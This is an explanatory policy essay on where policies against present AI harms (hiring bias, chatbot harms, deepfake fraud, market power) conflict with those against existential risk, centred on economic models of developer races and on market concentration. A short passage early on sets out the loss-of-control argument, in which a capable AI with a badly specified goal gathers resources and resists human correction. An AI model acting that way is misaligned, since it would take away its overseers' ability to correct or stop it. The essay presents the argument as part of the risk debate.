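# Reducing present AI harms and reducing existential risk: where the policies conflict and how they can be combined

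## The two aims and where their policies conflict

AI policymakers pursue two broad aims. One is to reduce the harm that AI systems and the companies behind them already cause, such as possible discrimination by hiring software, danger to chatbot users, fraud using copied faces and voices, and companies using their size to shut out rivals. The other is to reduce the chance that much more capable AI kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently unable to control its future. The two aims often need different laws, and some laws that serve one aim hinder the other.

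The policies conflict most plainly over how many companies should develop advanced AI. Competition authorities usually want more, or at least a fair chance for newcomers. Some analysts of existential risk want fewer, because they expect developers in a crowded field to race one another and skimp on safety.

In July 2024, the heads of the EU, British and American competition agencies published *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They warned that a few firms could come to control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that go into foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They also feared that the big digital platforms would extend their existing market power into AI. They want choice among diverse products and business models, but they don't specify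 how many developers would be enough.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would not give a number either when an interviewer asked in August 2026 whether four or five major laboratories were enough. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and worried more about the chips, power and construction they depend on. Recent cases fit that worry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and a reported FTC investigation of the chip designer Arm. Turkey's competition authority opened an inquiry into the whole AI sector in April 2026. Mondaq's *The Turkish Competition Authority Launches A Comprehensive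 Sector Inquiry* describes it as part of a worldwide trend.

The safety side has no agreed position to set against this. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a policy community divided over whether a centralised or a decentralised industry does less harm. With many developers, competition can lead firms to cut safety spending that doesn't win them customers, and regulators have dozens of companies to watch. But many developers can also catch one another's mistakes, and a failure at one does less damage than a failure at a dominant firm.

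### What each aim covers

Present harm, also called near-term harm, is harm that existing AI systems or the firms behind them already cause or will soon cause. The category is wide. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation, malicious use and socioeconomic harm. It has separate entries for fraud and for the concentration of power in whoever owns the strongest systems. A second classification sorts risks by who causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after a system's release. Neither classification separates present from existential risks. That distinction comes from the policy debate, and several risks belong to both categories.

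Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction alone. The broader definition, which they trace to the philosopher Toby Ord, also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The choice of definition matters to the question of whether the two aims compete. If a company or government used advanced AI to take power permanently, the broader definition would count it as an existential catastrophe even if no one died. On that definition, people worried about existential risk have their own reason to fear concentrated power.

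Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. The first is accident and misuse, especially involving weapons. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The second route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The argument is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, and that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gathers resources. A capable system with a badly specified goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and if it were far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they would fail.

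The two aims also call for different timing. A job applicant rejected by a biased program can sue and win compensation, but nobody can be compensated for extinction. LawAI notes that prevention is worth more where a harm is hard or impossible to reverse. Yet prevention means acting on thinner evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

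### Present harm in four cases

**Discrimination.** Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers using Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the claims proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that the ruling does not decide the merits. They say it matters because it extends the reach of California law to many plaintiffs who live and applied for work elsewhere, but who allege that the screening ran from Workday's California headquarters. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. In November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and described itself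 as a vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

**Unsafe consumer products.** In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. LawAI describes several such suits against chatbot companies, whose allegations include chatbots having sexual conversations with minors and encouraging addictive attachment. All of these claims are hard to prove because many things affect a teenager's mental health and the companies often hold the only data on how users behave.

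**Fraud and deepfakes.** Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, synthetic video and audio made to pass for real people. Bengio and colleagues consider individual cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery well documented, but find little systematic data on how often they occur or how much damage they do.

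**Market power.** In October 2025 Meta barred rival AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface that businesses use to reach customers, while exempting its own assistant, Meta AI. Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI* reports that small developers complained, the European Commission opened an investigation in December, and in March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee that the Commission thought too high for them to survive. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says the conduct infringes competition rules "at first sight", which leaves the final decision open. Meta called the order overreach and said it would appeal. It had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified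 keeping them out, but the Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

### The quarrel of 2023

Supporters of the two aims split publicly into rival camps within about ten weeks. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

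The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues that warned of bias, environmental harm and misplaced trust in ever larger language models. On 31 March, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They asked for rules requiring companies to be open about their systems and accountable for the results.

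On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included prominent academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' signatures made critics suspicious. Gebru asked in June why anyone should trust people who praised and funded the technology and then warned of its dangers. Critics have argued ever since that talk of extinction distracts from present harm.

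The camps were never clearly divided. Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on present harms because they distrusted the companies, but Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were in the camp concerned with existential risk. Many people hold both concerns. Swoboda and colleagues observe this among people who warn about existential risk, but give no count, and one of these colleagues, Risto Uuk, works at the institute that issued the pause letter. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of rogue AI, chairs an international report that covers scams and labour markets as well as loss of control.

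Institutions also hold both concerns, sometimes awkwardly. The European Commission ordered Meta to make room for rivals in June 2026, and in September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed calls to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made the call a week earlier, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and that President Trump had dismissed the alarm. Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026) reported that Europe's top competition official also spoke of the need to regulate AI companies the day after von der Leyen's speech. If the headline gives her view correctly, she sees no need to choose between competition and safety.

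### Three kinds of conflict

The two aims are in **direct opposition** when the same feature of a policy helps one and hurts the other. The standard case is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, said that building on such models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). LawAI agrees that they can disperse power, but adds that they make it harder to limit what malicious users can do and to enforce any rule. Because startups and would-be attackers benefit from the same open access, careful drafting can't separate the two effects. A legislator has to decide which effect weighs more or look for another instrument.

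**Competition for attention, money and legislative time.** Two policies may be compatible and still draw on the same budget. A laboratory can spend money removing bias and toxic content from its training data, for example. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as work that would count as ineffective under some models of existential risk. Expert attention is limited as well. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left those subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible only if those bodies do the work.

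Legislatures seem to have more room for AI bills than this suggests. LawAI counts over 1,200 in the US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. It worries that lawmakers will confuse the two aims. The press has called both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI legislation, but the first deals with biased automated decisions and the second with catastrophic risk. A lawmaker who treats AI as a single subject may pass one such law and think it covers both.

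A measure aimed at one problem can have **unintended side effects** on the other. The AI chip market is an example. According to LawAI, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for designing AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that the leading factories use. Competition authorities may object to so few firms controlling the market, but this concentration helps officials who want to know who is training dangerous models, because export controls and reporting duties need only a handful of companies to comply. An antitrust remedy that opened up the chip market would make those rules harder to enforce. Conversely, safety rules with high fixed costs can favour firms that already have large legal departments. Legislators can often reduce such effects by changing a threshold or an exemption, if someone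 notices them in time.

### The instruments in dispute

Five instruments recur, and two of them need some legal background. Developers who agree to slow down may break competition law, so some people propose an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors make agreements the law might otherwise forbid. According to Perlman, a senior US official said in September 2026 that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove state protections against present harm as well as the frontier laws of California and New York. Those two laws require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

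| Instrument | Claimed effect on present harm | Claimed effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| More developers | Reduces it: more choice, less market power | Raises it through race dynamics, the pressure to put speed before safety; others expect safety from redundancy |
| Open release of model weights | Reduces market power, but also helps fraudsters | Raises it: dangerous capabilities spread beyond recall; others value the dispersal of power |
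| Agreements to slow down | May raise it: rivals who coordinate can act as a cartel | Reduces it: safety work gets time to catch up |
| Rules for frontier developers | May raise market power if only large firms can bear the cost | Reduces it: outsiders learn of dangers and incidents sooner |
| Federal preemption of state laws | Raises it where state protections lapse without a replacement | Raises it if state frontier laws lapse; may reduce it if a stricter national rule replaces them |

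## The case for few developers or a common speed limit

A company that holds back a new model for a month of extra testing bears the whole cost of the delay. It loses a month's revenue and may lose customers to rivals. Everyone, including those rivals, shares the benefit of a slightly smaller chance of disaster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have little incentive to prevent harm that falls on outsiders or that nobody can trace to its source, and a developer that delays a release risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

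Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of this problem to work out how much danger rivalry adds and what would reduce it. This work suggests two remedies, which people often confuse. One is to have fewer developers, and the other is a speed limit that binds all of them. The models give conflicting results on the first and much stronger support for the second.

### The first race model

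Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

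In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning se more than a win by an equally careful rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ is at least en. Below complete safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. The risk is higher with five teams because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

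Even in this model, adding teams can reduce risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take shortcuts, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at one half and μ at 6, where skill counts for far more than shortcuts, the formula gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and about 0.5% for five. For most other conditions, Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through shared technology and common aims.

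### Racing for a prize with negative value

Later models look more like an industry. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Less therefore goes to safety across the industry, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes.

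The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative because the chance of doom outweighs the prize. Firms keep racing even then. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

This could explain why some executives warn of extinction while building the technology, which made critics suspicious in 2023. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Under the model, an executive can warn about the technology and race to build it without being a hypocrite, but this doesn't establish that any particular executive is sincere. A firm hoping for rules that burden its smaller rivals might behave in the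 same way.

The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and above the critical number it also increases the danger. When there are few firms, however, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has room to work on both safety and capability, according to UChicago Harris. A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a cautious public developer.

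A year earlier, one of the three had reached a different conclusion about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each firm decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology more competitive, but the loosest restraint that any firm chooses sets the chance of catastrophe for all. A single developer is safer than two. But if firms value winning little compared with avoiding catastrophe, two is the worst number, and further rivals make every firm less reckless. A small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many entrants, so each firm gains less from loosening restraint. The benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of firms, which gives 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five.

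The two conclusions differ because firms take different shares of the added danger into account in each model. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, a team's shortcut matters only if that team wins, so its share of the danger shrinks as more teams compete. In Polborn's model, a firm that goes further than its rivals raises the risk for everyone whether or not it wins, so having more competitors gives it no reason to discount that risk. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, merging three firms into two could make matters worse.

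### What a month of delay has to buy

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantified the difference between racing and a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each developer chooses how much goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If they survive, they compete for commercial leadership (the prize), and arriving early improves the odds of winning it.

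Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Delay gives safety research longer to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent living with a dangerous system. V, which he calls the value of a month, is the net amount by which one more month of delay would cut H if every developer took it. A racing developer accepts the month only if

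V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, the share of its value a payoff loses to a developer for each month it is delayed. Gan sets r at 0.25%, or 3% a year. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning. At his value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating any one rival by about 2.5. π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. If the prize is worth Π, and each developer has a business worth B that it keeps whether or not it wins, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

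The formula comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by waiting. If only one developer waits a month, the industry's hazard falls by just V/N, because the other developers' systems are as dangerous as before. The developer that waits loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning. Multiplying the gain and the losses by N gives the hurdle.

Suppose the prize is three times B. With two developers, π is 3/5 and the hurdle is 0.5% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month. With three, π is 1/2 and the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% × 2 × 1/2, or about 8.3%. With four, π is 3/7 and the hurdle is 1.0% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6%. Each added developer makes the prize a smaller part of the total, which lowers the hurdle, but also adds a rival to take the prize from, which raises the hurdle by more.

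| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
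| One of three restrains itself | – | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | – | 57% |

The 75% in this table is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The other rows show what follows if that starting point is right.

### Fewer developers or one rule for all

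Under a common rule everyone slows down together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the industry counts the whole hazard instead of a fraction. Only discounting remains in the hurdle, which drops to r, 33 times lower than for three racing developers. The resulting 6% comes from an extreme policy, since a research share of 0.06% for nearly six years is close to a complete stop.

In Gan's model, a common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 53% from cutting the number of developers from three to two and letting them race. Most of the danger therefore remains after such a merger. With a single developer, the formula gives a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule, because there is no rival to beat and no other developer's hazard to ignore. In the model, either one developer or a common rule is therefore better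 than a small group of racers, but the model has no term for what a monopolist might do with its power.

The effect of the number of developers is also less clear than the table suggests. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given research share doesn't depend on how many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three developers, and individual developers may slow down as more join. In the cases he calculated, total risk still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

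Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a limit on all of them. When one of the three slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds everyone. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals should slow down in response to a convincing commitment by one firm. In Gan's model, when N developers start level and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is three times B for three developers and eight times B for four.

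More spending on safety doesn't replace a speed limit either. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racers feel safe enough to raise their research share to 75%. Risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in the model because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. Publishing every capability finding immediately and in full would slow the race as much as a common rule does, because no developer could get ahead.

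The size of these effects depends on how dangerous development is. Gan recalculated the results for a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the racing hurdle is 6.9 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. The gap between racing and coordination has two causes, competition for the prize and each developer ignoring most of the hazard it creates, and their shares also change. Competition accounts for 65% of the gap in the high-hazard case and 44% in the low-hazard case, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

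At still lower hazards, below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no value of κ makes three developers settle at the 50% research share that Gan assumed. Discounting and ignored hazard alone would push them past that share. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff as his does. The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

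### Whether rivals can slow down by themselves

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they are right, promises to slow down are worthless without enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description. It argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it may bring less than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race too.

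*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a related objection with simple algebra. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If one side builds alone, it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, the chance of doom. Building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause once p passes 10%. Above that level, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Both outcomes are stable, so each side mainly needs assurance that the other will pause. The argument only works if both sides believe that p is high enough.

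Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found a similar structure in a much fuller model. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

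Which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, depends on the "effective hazard", a single rate that summarises how much disaster risk reduces the value of racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Two firms that race together raise their profits faster than the risk eats them away.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that won't.
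- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. The danger is now so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps going.

In the economists' example, g is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. If safety is already far behind, the leader races even in the equilibrium where firms would otherwise pace, so a late pacing agreement may not work.

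Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concluded that greater danger doesn't deter rivals from deploying AI when a catastrophe would hit both sides equally. The harm lowers the payoff from waiting as much as the payoff from deploying, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Greater danger instead widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy systems that they expect to do more harm than good, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in that model decide whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one and take the opponent's acceleration for granted.

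The two models differ largely in what a developer can achieve by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of danger, so its pause keeps both firms safer until the follower catches up. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting makes no one safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to fit better when one developer has a substantial lead, and Tan's when several developers are within weeks of one another.

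Tan would close the suicide region by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by having the winner share the prize. Gan's figures support sharing the prize. If the prize makes up a quarter of the total stakes instead of half, and κ stays the same, the risk with three racing developers falls from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three would bring.

Hidden capabilities make voluntary pacing harder. AI companies usually have stronger systems than they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, L, between building a system and revealing it by deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. Pacing can hold at any lag when development is very dangerous, and it can't hold at all when the danger is low. In the middle range, with an upper limit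 on the hazard, it holds only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the lag.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm observes the other through noisy signals. If information travels too slowly for one firm's stop to prompt the other to stop in time, racing forever can become self-enforcing. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

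This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. But their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. If firms can watch and react, the same knowledge lets each make its restraint depend on the other's. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can react, so the later models fit them better on this point.

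### People and language models in a race game

Almost all of this is theory, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher payoff for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a large prize but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

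The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. They also played Unsafe more often when they were behind, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the two fullest statistical models, the effect of race position is significant in one (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). These later findings still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

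Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared their choices with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. A model with an average close to the human one did not necessarily play like a human. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found that the human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three cautious ones.

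Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five language-model players, the only experiment here that varies the number of competitors. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the size of the group, and the pattern differed from model to model. But the models may not have understood the game well. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They treat their results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested.

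The game also lacks the most important feature of the race models, in which one developer's catastrophe ruins everyone. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner. The human experiment is therefore evidence that rivalry itself leads people to take more risk. Because every race had two players under the same rules, it can't show that a third would make things worse or that a common limit would help.

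### What the models leave out

The race models leave out most of what competition authorities care about. Gan's model has no prices or consumer demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose from a slower industry. It also leaves out everyone's losses in a catastrophe except the developers', so it probably understates the case for slowing down. None of these models includes the possibility that a dominant firm, or a group that sets the common speed, abuses its position.

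Competition can have a different effect in models that include customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled everyday risks, such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation, in a supply chain where one company provides the underlying language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. In the model, competition generally leads the companies selling the products to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit. The case for few developers therefore concerns shared catastrophes at the frontier and doesn't apply to every AI product.

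These arguments also mostly leave out foreign rivals. Gan's common rule binds a domestic industry. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model are profit-maximising firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments face the same choice between speed and safety, especially when they believe other countries aren't taking comparable measures. A national speed limit could give foreign developers a chance to get ahead, just as one company's caution gives its domestic rivals that chance. Merging domestic developers wouldn't remove the pressure from foreign competition either.

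## The case for many developers and dispersed power

A developer could take great care to avoid a catastrophe and still overcharge its customers, favour its own products and cut off users it dislikes. The race models mostly omit these harms, but anti-monopoly advocates and many AI ethics researchers put them first. When Bender, Gebru and their colleagues responded to the pause letter in 2023, they counted concentrated power among the harms that AI companies were already causing. If they are right, leaving development to fewer companies would reward the firms responsible for present harm and make those firms harder to correct.

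The Open Markets Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against monopoly, makes the political case in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). It argues that a market run by a few firms gives customers less choice, including among safe models, and makes hospitals, banks and public services depend on the same few suppliers. The institute rejects the claim that the United States must protect its largest technology companies to stay ahead, because those companies often buy or restrict the start-ups that might replace them.

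### Why AI markets tend to concentrate

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) points out that developers pay a very large sum once to train a model and then very little for each answer. It cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. A developer that spreads $100 million over a billion answers has to recover 10 cents on each, while a rival that sells 100 billion answers has to recover only a tenth of a cent, so the larger firm can charge less and still make money. One model can also plan holidays and check code with only minor changes, so a single developer can serve many industries more cheaply than several specialists could.

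A single producer would be cheapest, because rivals that train similar models duplicate the expense. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Established firms also have inputs that newcomers struggle to get, such as private data from search and email, computing power and experienced engineers. Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to lead at the frontier and fierce competition among developers of less advanced models.

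They thought learning from users' conversations gave the leader only a small extra advantage. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives this feedback much more weight. In its economic model, a market tips towards monopoly once new data improves an AI model fast enough relative to how quickly old data loses value.

The cost of staying at the frontier of AI has risen steeply since 2023. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developers have turned to the big cloud companies for both funding and computing power.

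*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how these deals work. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer pays to use the investor's computers, and the investor books that spending as revenue. If the developer's value rises, the investor can also report the gain as income. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma draws on an FTC staff report (2025) on these partnerships to argue that the deals bind the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

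### Market shares and cloud ties in 2026

The United States has about five frontier developers. Epoch AI, a research group, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced. China also has frontier developers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a sample of 164 frontier models released in 2025. Chinese organisations produced 79 of them and American organisations produced 68.

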